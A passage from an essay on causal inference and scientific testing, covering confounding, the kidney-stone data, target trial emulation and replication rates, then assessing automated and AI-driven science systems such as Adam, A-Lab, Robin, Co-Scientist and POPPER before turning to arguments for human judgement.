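Pearl represents such assumptions in a *causal diagram*, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. In this example, arrows run from severity to the drug, from severity to death, and from the drug to death. Comparing patients of equal severity blocks the misleading path through severity. The diagram also shows which variables should not be held fixed. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure would hide its benefit. If nobody recorded the only confounder, a helpful drug and a useless one could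 produce exactly the same data, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

Hernán asks researchers to describe the *target trial*, the experiment they would run if they could, and then imitate it with existing records. If they can't describe one, the question may be too vague. For example, "Does obesity shorten life?" could be a question about reducing weight through diet, drugs or surgery, which may have different effects.

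Describing the trial also prevents some errors unrelated to confounders. Suppose researchers compare people who started a drug within a year of diagnosis with people who did not. Anyone who died in the first week probably counts as untreated, so even a useless drug seems to prolong life. In a trial, patients join their groups at the start, and anyone imitating a trial must follow the same rule. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a Swedish example about when to start dialysis. Researchers who used records to imitate a trial called IDEAL got a result consistent with the trial's, while conventional analyses with this kind of timing error pointed the other way.

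### The kidney-stone data

In 1986 the urologist C. R. Charig and his colleagues published success rates for several kidney-stone treatments. Treatment A was open surgery, and in treatment B surgeons removed the stone through a small puncture in the back. *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Julious and Mullee, 1994) later used the figures to explain confounding.

| Stones | Successes with A | Successes with B |
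|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment B for kidney stones did better overall, but treatment A did better for both small and large stones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of the patients who had A had large stones, compared with 23% of those who had B.

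To remove the influence of stone size, Pearl's adjustment formula estimates what would have happened if every patient had received the same treatment:

P(success | do(A)) = Σₛ P(success | A, s) × P(s)

Here do(A) means giving everyone A, s is the size of the stone, and P(s) is the share of all 700 patients with stones of that size. That share is 51% for small stones and 49% for large ones, so

A: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833

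B: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779

After adjustment, A succeeds in 83% of cases and B in 78%.

The formula requires *overlap*, which means that some patients with each size of stone received each treatment, as the table shows they did. It also requires *unconfoundedness*, which means that among patients with stones of the same size, those who had A and those who had B would have done equally well, on average, if given the same treatment. This can't be checked from the table. If surgeons tended to avoid open surgery for frail patients, A's advantage might come from its healthier patients. The advantage could also be due to chance, since the adjusted difference is five percentage points and its margin of error is about seven.

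We also can't tell from the numbers alone whether to adjust at all. Suppose the rows had recorded whether each patient caught an infection after treatment, instead of the size of the stone. The infection could not have influenced the choice of treatment, and would be one of the ways the treatment affected the result. The bottom row would then be the right comparison, if nothing else confounded it, and B would be better. Every figure in the table could be the same, so we need to know how the data arose to decide which treatment to prefer.

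### Testing the assumptions

Researchers can't test unconfoundedness directly, but they can look for signs that it is false. One way is to repeat the analysis with an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. If they still find an effect, something is wrong with the analysis. Epidemiologists call this a negative-control outcome, while economists usually call it a placebo test.

*Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* (Lyth, Spreco and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on the records of 245,696 Swedes aged 65 and over. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and country of birth, the 2024–25 vaccine appeared to cut hospital admissions for COVID-19 by 75%. But vaccinated people also died from any cause at only 43% of the rate of unvaccinated people. The vaccine can't have prevented that many deaths, because 4,822 people died during the study and only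 519 went to hospital with COVID-19. Leaving out those 519 barely changed the result. The gap in deaths was widest in the first 90 days, as one would expect if people close to death were not getting vaccinated.

The team concluded that frailty, which the records did not fully capture, had influenced who got the vaccine. The vaccine may still have worked. Among people who had their original COVID-19 vaccinations but had skipped the previous year's update, the gap in deaths almost disappeared. In that group the vaccine still appeared to cut admissions by 65%, although the plausible range was wide, from 34% to 82%.

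Researchers can also keep the outcome and substitute a treatment that should not affect it. *Quantifying and Adjusting for Confounding From Health-Seeking Behavior and Health Care Access* describes a study that tested whether flu vaccination appeared to prevent COVID-19 before any COVID-19 vaccine was available in the UK. Any apparent protection would suggest that people who get vaccinated differ in other ways from those who don't.

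Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, say that a substitute treatment used to detect confounding must have no causal link to the outcome but must share the real treatment's confounders. *Long-term neurologic outcomes of COVID-19* reports a placebo treatment that meets only the first condition. It compares people who had a flu vaccine on odd-numbered days with those who had one on even-numbered days. Whether the day was odd or even should not affect their health, but it is also unrelated to why some people catch COVID-19. The comparison might expose a faulty analysis, but it would miss confounding. Even a well-chosen substitute can mislead, because two biases may cancel out, or the substitute may have a bias of its own that the main analysis doesn't share.

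A third test is to work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues applied it to smoking in 1959. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers only because of some hidden factor, that factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a factor.

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a stricter limit. Let a be the ratio by which the factor is more common among treated people, and b the ratio by which it raises the risk of the outcome. The factor can create an apparent risk ratio of at most

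ab / (a + b − 1)

With a = 9, this stays below 9 however large b is. If a and b are equal, both must be about 17.5 for it to reach 9. This common value is the *E-value*, which equals R + √(R(R − 1)) for an observed risk ratio R.

For the kidney stones, A's adjusted success rate is 1.07 times B's, which gives an E-value of only 1.34, so a fairly ordinary difference in patients' health could account for A's advantage. An E-value does not measure how likely such a difference is, as *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out, so someone who knows the subject has to judge that.

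### Comparisons with randomised trials

The most direct way to test how reliable causal analysis is is to apply it to a question that a randomised trial has already answered. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 for a US programme that gave work experience to people with very poor job prospects. In the trial, the programme raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with men from national surveys and applied the standard statistical adjustments. The resulting estimates varied widely, and many showed large losses in earnings.

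The survey men were a poor comparison. In 1975 they earned about $14,000 on average in one survey and $19,000 in the other, compared with $3,000 for the men in the trial. Newer methods discard people who have no counterpart in the other group. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used this approach and came close to the trial's result for some of LaLonde's men.

In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2024) tried about ten methods on several versions of the data. In the version that most researchers use, all the methods estimated a gain, and several came close to the trial's figure of $1,794. In LaLonde's original sample of men, the newer methods mostly agreed once the groups overlapped, but most of them estimated a loss. Agreement between methods is weak evidence here because they all assume unconfoundedness, so one missing confounder can bias all their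 estimates.

Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, using earnings in 1975, before the training began. Every method estimated a large loss in earnings that the training could not have caused, even in the version where the main estimates were nearly right. The test required leaving 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, so the failure may partly reflect that omission. But a researcher without a trial for comparison would have had good reason to distrust the estimates and no way to know that some were accurate.

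Medicine provides a larger set of comparisons. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023), part of the RCT-DUPLICATE project, used US insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. The team matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered each plan before looking at how patients on each drug had fared. It divided the imitations into the close and looser groups below after seeing those results.

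| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 close imitations | 16 looser imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

Claims studies agreed well with trials when the claims recorded the outcome reliably and the trial compared two active drugs, or when researchers could find a reasonable stand-in for a placebo. They agreed less well when treatment began in hospital, where the claims don't record drugs, when the benefit took a long time to appear, or when patients had to stop their existing medicine to join the trial. In IMPACT, a trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease, the new treatment reduced flare-ups by 15%, but the claims suggested an increase of 13%.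 Some participants had to stop their usual medicine to join, so the trial partly measured the effect of stopping it. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results*, found that hospital starts, delayed effects and stopped medicines accounted for nearly all the disagreement beyond chance. They chose among ten possible explanations using only 29 pairs of studies, so their model may fit these trials better than it would fit new ones.

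These figures are probably close to the best the method can achieve with insurance claims, because the team chose trials that looked easy to imitate. Removing one or two unusual trials moved the overall correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. A broader review by Wang, Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 across 106 pairs of studies, and 0.83 among the 62 closest imitations. The trials' results were already public when researchers imitated them, and only 17 of the 49 studies had registered a protocol, so some researchers may have published only the imitations that worked.

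Predictions made before a trial's results are known are a more severe test, because nobody can tune them to match the results. Wang and Schneeweiss (2026), in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*, presented predictions for seven trials. Six of the trials now have results, and four of those six predictions fell within the trial's confidence interval. One prediction was for SOUL, a trial of semaglutide tablets for people with diabetes. In the unadjusted records, patients on the drug had heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths at 0.54 times the rate of the comparison group. After adjustment the ratio was 0.85, and the trial's result was 0.86. Six trials are too few to give a precise success rate.

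Wang and Schneeweiss suggest first imitating a completed trial, then applying the same data and methods to a related question that no trial has answered. This assumes the errors will be similar in both cases, an assumption they describe as untestable.

### Explanations of neural networks

The same reasoning applies to theories about how a neural network produces its answers. Researchers can run a network twice on the same input, once normally and once with an internal component changed, and observe both potential outcomes. This is impossible with a patient, who cannot be both treated and untreated.

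*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses causal analysis to test two explanations of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. It might have memorised a direct link between the two cities, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital. The researchers located internal features, or patterns of activity, that seemed to represent Texas, and replaced them with features for California. The answer changed to Sacramento. The two-step explanation predicts this change, whereas a direct link does not.

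This kind of test can pass a false explanation if the change puts the network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily that happens. Suppose the activity of two neurons, plotted as a point, always stays within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural states. Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The network may then use a pathway that is normally dormant and give the predicted answer for a different reason.

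Grant and colleagues built artificial examples in which this happens. They also found that three common kinds of intervention pushed real networks' internal states away from their normal range. They note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied the strength of features by up to 15 in some experiments. This doesn't show that the Texas explanation is wrong, because later parts of a network may ignore an unnatural change. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem in a language model with 7 billion parameters by training the intervention to stay closer to natural states, with no loss of accuracy, but they don't consider this a complete solution.

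The test can also reject a true explanation. If two components do the same job, disabling one may change nothing, even though the network normally uses it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining several interventions. Restoring a component's normal activity should restore the behaviour, disabling the component should remove it, and altering unrelated components should have little effect. The results should also hold for inputs not used to form the explanation, since a component may matter for questions about Dallas but not for questions about Paris.

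## The case for targeted experiments

Researchers who analyse existing records have to assume that they know the confounders. An experimenter can avoid that assumption by deciding who receives a treatment. The statistician Ronald Fisher, the philosopher Deborah Mayo and the computer scientist Ross King all hold that we have reason to believe a theory about the world when it passes a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Fisher worked out how to design such tests, Mayo has developed an account of what passing one establishes, and King builds robots that run them.

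### Randomisation

In Fisher's best-known example, from *The Design of Experiments* (1935), a woman said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into her cup first. He proposed giving her eight cups, four of each kind, in random order, and asking her to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance (1.4%) of getting them all right. If she picked even one wrong cup, the result would not be convincing evidence for her claim, because a guesser gets at least three of the four right 24% of the time.

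The 1 in 70 figure is correct only because the order of the cups is random. If an assistant always poured the milk-first cups last, they would be hotter, and the taster might pick them out by temperature. A random order breaks any systematic link between when the milk was poured and the other features of the cups, including features nobody has thought of.

Random assignment does the same for patients. Suppose half the patients in a trial are frail and nobody has recorded which ones. If researchers randomly split 1,000 patients into two equal groups, the shares of frail patients will typically differ by about three percentage points. With only 20 patients, the typical difference is more than 20 points. A trial's margin of error allows for such imbalances, so the statistician doesn't need to know that frailty matters.

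A trial can also test a step in a theory that everyone has taken for granted. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients who had them were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned patients to a placebo or to one of two of these drugs, encainide or flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

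### Severe tests

A *severe test* is one that a theory would probably fail if it were false. Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) applies this idea to each claim someone might draw from an experiment. In her view, data support a claim only if they fit it and the same procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 units on average, with a standard error of 2. We can measure how severely the trial has tested the claim that the true average reduction is greater than m by calculating the probability that the trial would have found a reduction smaller than 4 if the true reduction were exactly m. If the estimate is normally distributed, this probability is Φ((4 − m)/2), where Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution below z.

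| Claim about the true effect | Severity |
|---|---|
| Greater than 0 | 0.98 |
| Greater than 2 | 0.84 |
| Greater than 4 | 0.50 |
| Greater than 6 | 0.16 |

The trial is therefore a severe test of the claim that the drug works at all, but a poor test of the claim that it lowers blood pressure by more than 4 units.

Severity also depends on what the researchers did before they reported a result. If they measure 20 independent outcomes of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one will look significant 64% of the time. A paper that mentions only that outcome looks like a paper about a well-planned trial. Researchers can prevent this by registering their hypothesis and analysis in advance. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with *registered reports*, which journals accept before the results are known. The first hypothesis succeeded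 in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports. Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but if 96% of hypotheses succeed, researchers are probably not testing them severely.

A very implausible claim can pass a severe test and still be more likely false than true, as Bayes' theorem shows. Mayo accepts this because she uses severity to measure how well a claim has been tested, not how probable it is, and because she doubts that scientists can assign meaningful prior probabilities to most theories.

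### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers who are willing to assign probabilities can calculate which experiment is likely to teach them most. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this in 1956, using Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If a result is positive with probability q, the uncertainty about it, in bits, is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This is 1 when q is 0.5 and 0 when the result is certain. An experiment's expected information is the uncertainty about its result, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which theory was true. The subtraction removes the uncertainty due to noise and leaves only the uncertainty due to not knowing which theory is true.

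Take two equally likely theories and a test that is positive with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Overall, the result is positive half the time, so

H(0.5) − ½[H(0.9) + H(0.1)] = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5 instead, the result is positive 55% of the time, and

H(0.55) − ½[H(0.6) + H(0.5)] = 0.9928 − 0.9855 = 0.0073 bits

The theories started with one bit of uncertainty between them. The first test removes about half of it on average, and the second removes less than 1%. A positive result raises the favoured theory's probability from 50% to 90% in the first test, but only to 55% in the second. Independent repetitions can't provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone, so it would take at least 73 runs of the second test to match one run of the first.

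The best choice of experiment also depends on cost and on what researchers already believe. If one of the theories is already 99% likely, the first test is expected to provide only 0.025 bits of information. In 2004, King's team tested a cost-based strategy on a part of yeast metabolism that biologists already understood. Choosing experiments by their expected value reached the right answers at about a third of the cost of always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth of the cost of choosing at random.

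The calculation compares only the theories on the list. If both are false, an informative experiment may still point strongly to one of them.

### When a prediction fails

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a theory in isolation. To derive a prediction O from a theory T, physicists also need auxiliary assumptions A, about things like their instruments and the absence of outside influences. Since the prediction has the form (T ∧ A) → O, if O doesn't happen, it follows only that at least one of T and A is false.

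This problem arose twice with Newton's theory of gravity. By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its calculated path. The calculation assumed that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier dropped that assumption and worked out where such a planet would have to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was also turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. The excess is now put at 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree. He proposed another unseen planet, later called Vulcan, but astronomers searched for decades without a confirmed sighting. This time Newton's theory was at fault. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra 43 arcseconds without another planet.

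Popper replied to Duhem that scientists may change an auxiliary assumption if the new one can itself be tested. By this rule, Le Verrier was right to propose both Neptune and Vulcan, since astronomers could look for each, and they were right to lose confidence in Vulcan when they couldn't find it. But they couldn't tell from the rule how long to keep looking.

Mayo's answer is to test the assumptions separately. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos arriving from the CERN laboratory in Switzerland about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Physicists examined the timing system rather than choosing by taste whether to blame relativity or the equipment. They found a badly connected optical fibre, and other detectors at the same site measured no such effect.

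Bayesians such as Jon Dorling reply that a failed prediction usually counts more against whichever part was less certain. Suppose the theory is 95% likely and the auxiliary assumption is 60% likely, independently. The prediction can't fail if both are true. If either is false, suppose it fails half the time. After a failure, the theory is still 88% likely, but the auxiliary assumption is only 7% likely. This resembles the case of Uranus, where astronomers had far more evidence for Newton's theory than for the claim that they had found every planet.

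These replies show how scientists can sensibly decide what to blame for a failed prediction, though a single failure is rarely enough to decide. Duhem's problem is worst when there are many assumptions and they are hard to test, as is often the case in biology and psychology.

### How often results replicate

Fisher put little weight on a single significant result. He thought scientists had demonstrated an effect only when they knew how to run an experiment that would rarely fail to show it. Several large projects have applied that standard to published work.

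| Project | Field | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, 2015 | Psychology | 36% of studies |
| Many Labs 2, 2018 | Psychology | 15 of 28 findings (54%) |
| Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, 2021 | Cancer biology | 51 of 112 effects (46%) |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2025 | Biomedicine | About a fifth of experiments |
| SCORE, 2026 | Social and behavioural sciences | About half of 164 papers |

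The projects defined success differently, so small differences between the rows mean little. The psychology projects mainly judged success by whether the repeat gave a statistically significant result in the same direction. The cancer project required an effect to pass at least three of five criteria, and the Brazilian project required it to pass at least half of the criteria that applied.

Effects were also smaller in the replications, averaging about half their original size in the 2015 psychology project. In the cancer project, the median effect among originally positive results was 85% smaller. One reason is that journals prefer significant results, so they publish many studies in which chance exaggerated the effect.

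A failed replication doesn't prove the original claim was false, because Duhem's problem applies to replications too. The replication may have been too small, or may have changed something that mattered. Many Labs 2 tested the second possibility by repeating 28 findings with thousands of people in dozens of places. Results varied little between places, so differences in setting probably explain few of the failures in that project.

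Poor records are a separate problem. The cancer researchers planned to repeat 193 experiments but completed only 50. None of the original papers described an experiment in enough detail for the researchers to write a protocol without asking the authors for more information.

### Robots in the laboratory

King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) address poor records by having a machine run the whole experiment and log every step. *The Automation of Science* describes their robot, Adam, which looked for the genes that code for 13 enzymes in baker's yeast. Biologists thought that yeast had these enzymes but had not identified the genes.

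Adam's software proposed 20 pairings of a yeast gene with an enzyme it might code for. According to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010), the software found genes that code for each enzyme in other organisms and searched for similar genes in yeast. It then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to work out which nutrients should change the growth of a strain without the proposed gene. Robot arms grew that strain and normal yeast, each with and without the nutrients, and the software compared their growth curves. Adam could start about 1,000 such experiments a day.

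The experiments supported, at the usual 5% significance level, 12 pairings with no earlier evidence. The growth curves were indirect evidence, so the team took three genes that Adam had linked to one enzyme, purified their proteins and tested the proteins by hand. All three worked as predicted, although only two were among the 12 new pairings.

A literature search gave the team an accidental test of Adam's accuracy. It found strong published support, missing from Adam's database, for six of Adam's 20 pairings. Five of the six had passed Adam's test, and Adam had wrongly rejected the other. Six is a very small sample, and the team had no matching set of false pairings from which to estimate how often Adam accepts false ones.

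At least one of Adam's conclusions is probably false. Its experiments with 11 nutrients led to the conclusion that the gene YIL033C codes for the enzyme glutaminase. But the gene helps regulate metabolism, which could also explain the growth curves. Adam's model did not include that kind of regulation, so the software could not test this alternative. This is Duhem's problem in reverse, since a wrong auxiliary assumption can also make a prediction succeed. Sparkes and colleagues add that the gene may both code for glutaminase and regulate metabolism.

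People built Adam's model and chose the enzymes to study. The University of Cambridge reports that the biologists Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir also designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. Adam could then run a *closed loop*, in which a system proposes, tests and revises theories without human intervention. However, King and colleagues advised keeping a technician nearby.

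CAMEO, a system that Gilad Kusne of NIST and colleagues described in 2020, chose experiments by what they were likely to reveal. The team wanted an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium for storing data, one whose optical properties change as much as possible when it switches between two states. They made a film containing 177 different compositions. CAMEO controlled an X-ray beam at a laboratory in California and, after each measurement, picked the composition that would best improve its map of crystal structures or was likely to have the best properties. It found the best composition in 19 rounds, which took about 10 hours instead of an estimated 90. The team then built devices from the new material and confirmed that its optical contrast was up to three times that of a standard alloy. This result was easy to check because instruments can measure optical contrast almost directly.

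A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, runs experiments whose measurements need more interpretation. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. People selected the targets from compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes, partly by learning from published ones, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The system then took X-ray diffraction patterns of the products, and other software judged whether each target was present.

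In 2024 Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's diffraction patterns and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, they thought it had probably made a known compound in which two metals share the same positions at random. In the predicted compound, each metal has its own position. The two can give very similar patterns, and A-Lab's software had not properly considered the disordered version. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The dispute is mainly about what the robots made, and they may still have followed every recipe correctly.

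Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that this is a general difference between natural science and mathematics. A proof assistant accepts a proof or reports an error within seconds, whereas making a new material may take months, and somebody still has to interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

### Robin and Co-Scientist

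In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two systems that use language models to propose experiments, which people then carry out. One of them, Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, was used to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. According to an earlier preprint, *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the system read the literature, proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to swallow and clear away debris, and then ranked 30 existing drugs that might do this.

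The researchers tested the top five candidates. Robin had suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of photoreceptors, but the team used beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, because the beads were easier to get. Robin analysed the data and found that a compound called Y-27632 made the cells take up more beads. Robin then proposed more drugs, and ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, did best.

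The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Robin's analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase in uptake, but a human analysis of the same experiment showed a 1.75-fold increase. The human analyst also subtracted background light, but there was too little of it to explain most of the gap. The comparison with Y-27632 is weak too, because the team used ripasudil at five times the concentration. Ghareeb and colleagues say a definitive comparison would need tests at different doses.

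The *Nature* version adds tests in primary human retinal stem cells and another candidate drug, KL001, according to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), which they updated when the paper came out. The experiments support the claim that these drugs make cells in a dish swallow more. That this would slow patients' loss of sight is a much larger claim, and the team acknowledges in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that ripasudil needs further validation.

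Google's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses, has AI agents criticise them, and ranks them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists chose five drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 highest-ranked suggestions, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The team also asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three of those, and one, KIRA6, inhibited the cells.

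KIRA6 halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while a non-leukaemia control line needed 180 nanomolar. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so they were less sensitive than the control. A success rate of three in five is also hard to interpret without knowing how many drugs would have worked if the oncologists had chosen from a list without Co-Scientist's help.

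In another test, Co-Scientist suggested three types of drug for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Scientists tried them on miniature livers grown from human cells, and *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three reduced fibrosis. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat a cancer.

The most striking case concerned how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. Co-Scientist's top-ranked explanation was that they use tails from many different viruses to enter new hosts. A team at Imperial College London had already confirmed this by experiment but had not published it. Correctly predicting an unpublished result can be a severe test, because the system could not have copied the answer. However, *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the researchers had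 given Co-Scientist one of their earlier papers, which described these pieces of DNA taking viral tails. That made the right answer much easier to guess and the test less severe.

### Testing many implications at once

Systems like these can propose far more theories than anybody can test in a laboratory. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, ICML 2025) describes POPPER, a system that uses language-model agents to run a series of tests on each theory and limits how often it accepts a false one.

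If the theory is that a certain gene regulates an immune protein called interleukin-2, the *null hypothesis* is that the gene does not. In POPPER, one agent proposes something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, such as that the gene is no more active in immune tissue than elsewhere. Another model checks that this follows from the null hypothesis. A second agent then writes code to test it on existing data and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. POPPER is designed to refute the null hypothesis, whereas Karl Popper wanted scientists to try to refute the theory itself.

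Running several tests and stopping at the first success would let in too many false theories. With five independent tests at the 10% level, a false theory would pass 41% of the time. POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an *e-value*,

e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

and multiplies the e-values together. If the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of e is ∫₀¹ κp^(κ−1) dp = 1. The running product then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays fair games. However the gambler chooses when to stop, the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 1 in 10. POPPER accepts the theory if the product reaches 10, which keeps the false acceptance rate at or below 10%.

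Huang and colleagues give the example of the gene ZAP70. Their figures fit κ = ½, so e = 1/(2√p). The first test found nothing (p = 1), which gives an e-value of 0.5. The second had p = 0.0088 and raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third also found nothing and halved the product to 1.33. The fourth had p = 0.00047, which raised it to about 31, and POPPER accepted the theory.

The guarantee holds only if each test follows from the null hypothesis and the agents choose the test without knowing its result. POPPER therefore shows the designing agent only the names and descriptions of the data, but a language model might still remember the data from its training.

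The team measured the false acceptance rate by shuffling columns of the data to remove any real relationship. They measured the pass rate for true theories using theories that earlier research supports.

| Set of theories | False acceptance rate | Pass rate of true theories |
|---|---|---|
| Six fields, including economics and biology | 10.3% | 64% |
| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59% |

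The results are close to the 10% target. Without the relevance check, the false acceptance rates on the two gene sets rose to 34% and 30%, because the agents used tests that had little to do with the theory. The choice of language model mattered even more. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 theories. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians, a small sample, had error rates similar to POPPER's on the interleukin-2 task, but POPPER was 9.7 times faster.

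Because shuffling removes every relationship from the data, these error rates measure only how often POPPER mistakes chance for an effect. They don't measure how often it would accept a false causal theory because a confounder produced a real correlation. POPPER can in principle order new laboratory experiments, which would help catch such errors, but in these tests it only analysed existing data.

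Huang and colleagues also warn that when true theories are rare, most of the accepted theories can be false. If one theory in ten were true, and POPPER accepted 60% of true theories and 9% of false ones, 57% of the theories it accepted would be false.

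## The case that human judgement cannot be replaced

Before anyone can run a proof checker or an experiment, someone has to decide which theory is worth checking, what its terms should mean and which observations bear on it. Several philosophers and mathematicians argue that no fixed procedure can make these decisions. They conclude that research will always need *judgement-heavy criticism*, in which the verdict depends on how an expert weighs the considerations.

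### Judgement in science

Pierre Duhem pointed out that physicists can't tell from a failed prediction alone which assumption to drop, and he thought they choose by *good sense*. His example was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had long defended the theory that light consists of particles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Biot gave it up after Léon Foucault showed in 1850 that light travels more slowly in water. Biot could have kept the theory by changing an assumption about how water acts on the particles. Duhem thought this would have broken no rule of logic but would have shown poor sense.

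If Duhem is right, no procedure can determine when a theory's defenders should stop repairing it. Bayesians can calculate how much a failure should count against each assumption, but only after somebody has judged how likely each one was beforehand. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that capable physicists may disagree for a long time.

The philosopher Helen Longino argues in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that deciding what an observation is evidence for also takes judgement. Some anthropologists took early stone tools as evidence that men's hunting drove human evolution. Others replied that women could have used the same stones to gather and prepare plants. Each side relied on an assumption about who made the tools and why. People tend not to notice an assumption that everyone around them shares, and a statistical test depends on the assumptions of whoever designs it. Longino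 therefore wants criticism from people with different standpoints, in a community that responds to objections regardless of who raises them.

The physicist David Deutsch asks whether a theory is a good explanation, meaning one that is *hard to vary*. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he contrasts two explanations of winter. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess of the harvest grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could swap in other gods with other motives and explain winter equally well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans away from the Sun for part of the year. The tilt implies that the hemispheres have opposite seasons, and nobody could drop that implication while keeping the tilt.

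Deutsch thinks that being testable is not enough to make a theory worth testing. In an earlier book he imagined a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test it, but scientists rightly don't bother, because nothing explains why grass would work or why the dose should be a kilogram. Statisticians can penalise a formula for having many adjustable numbers, but a myth has none, so a reader has to judge which of its details could change.

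### Judgement in mathematics

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that even proof depends on a community. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in other work. A formal proof that a program is correct is so long and dull that nobody will do any of this, so the three thought it would never earn the same trust.

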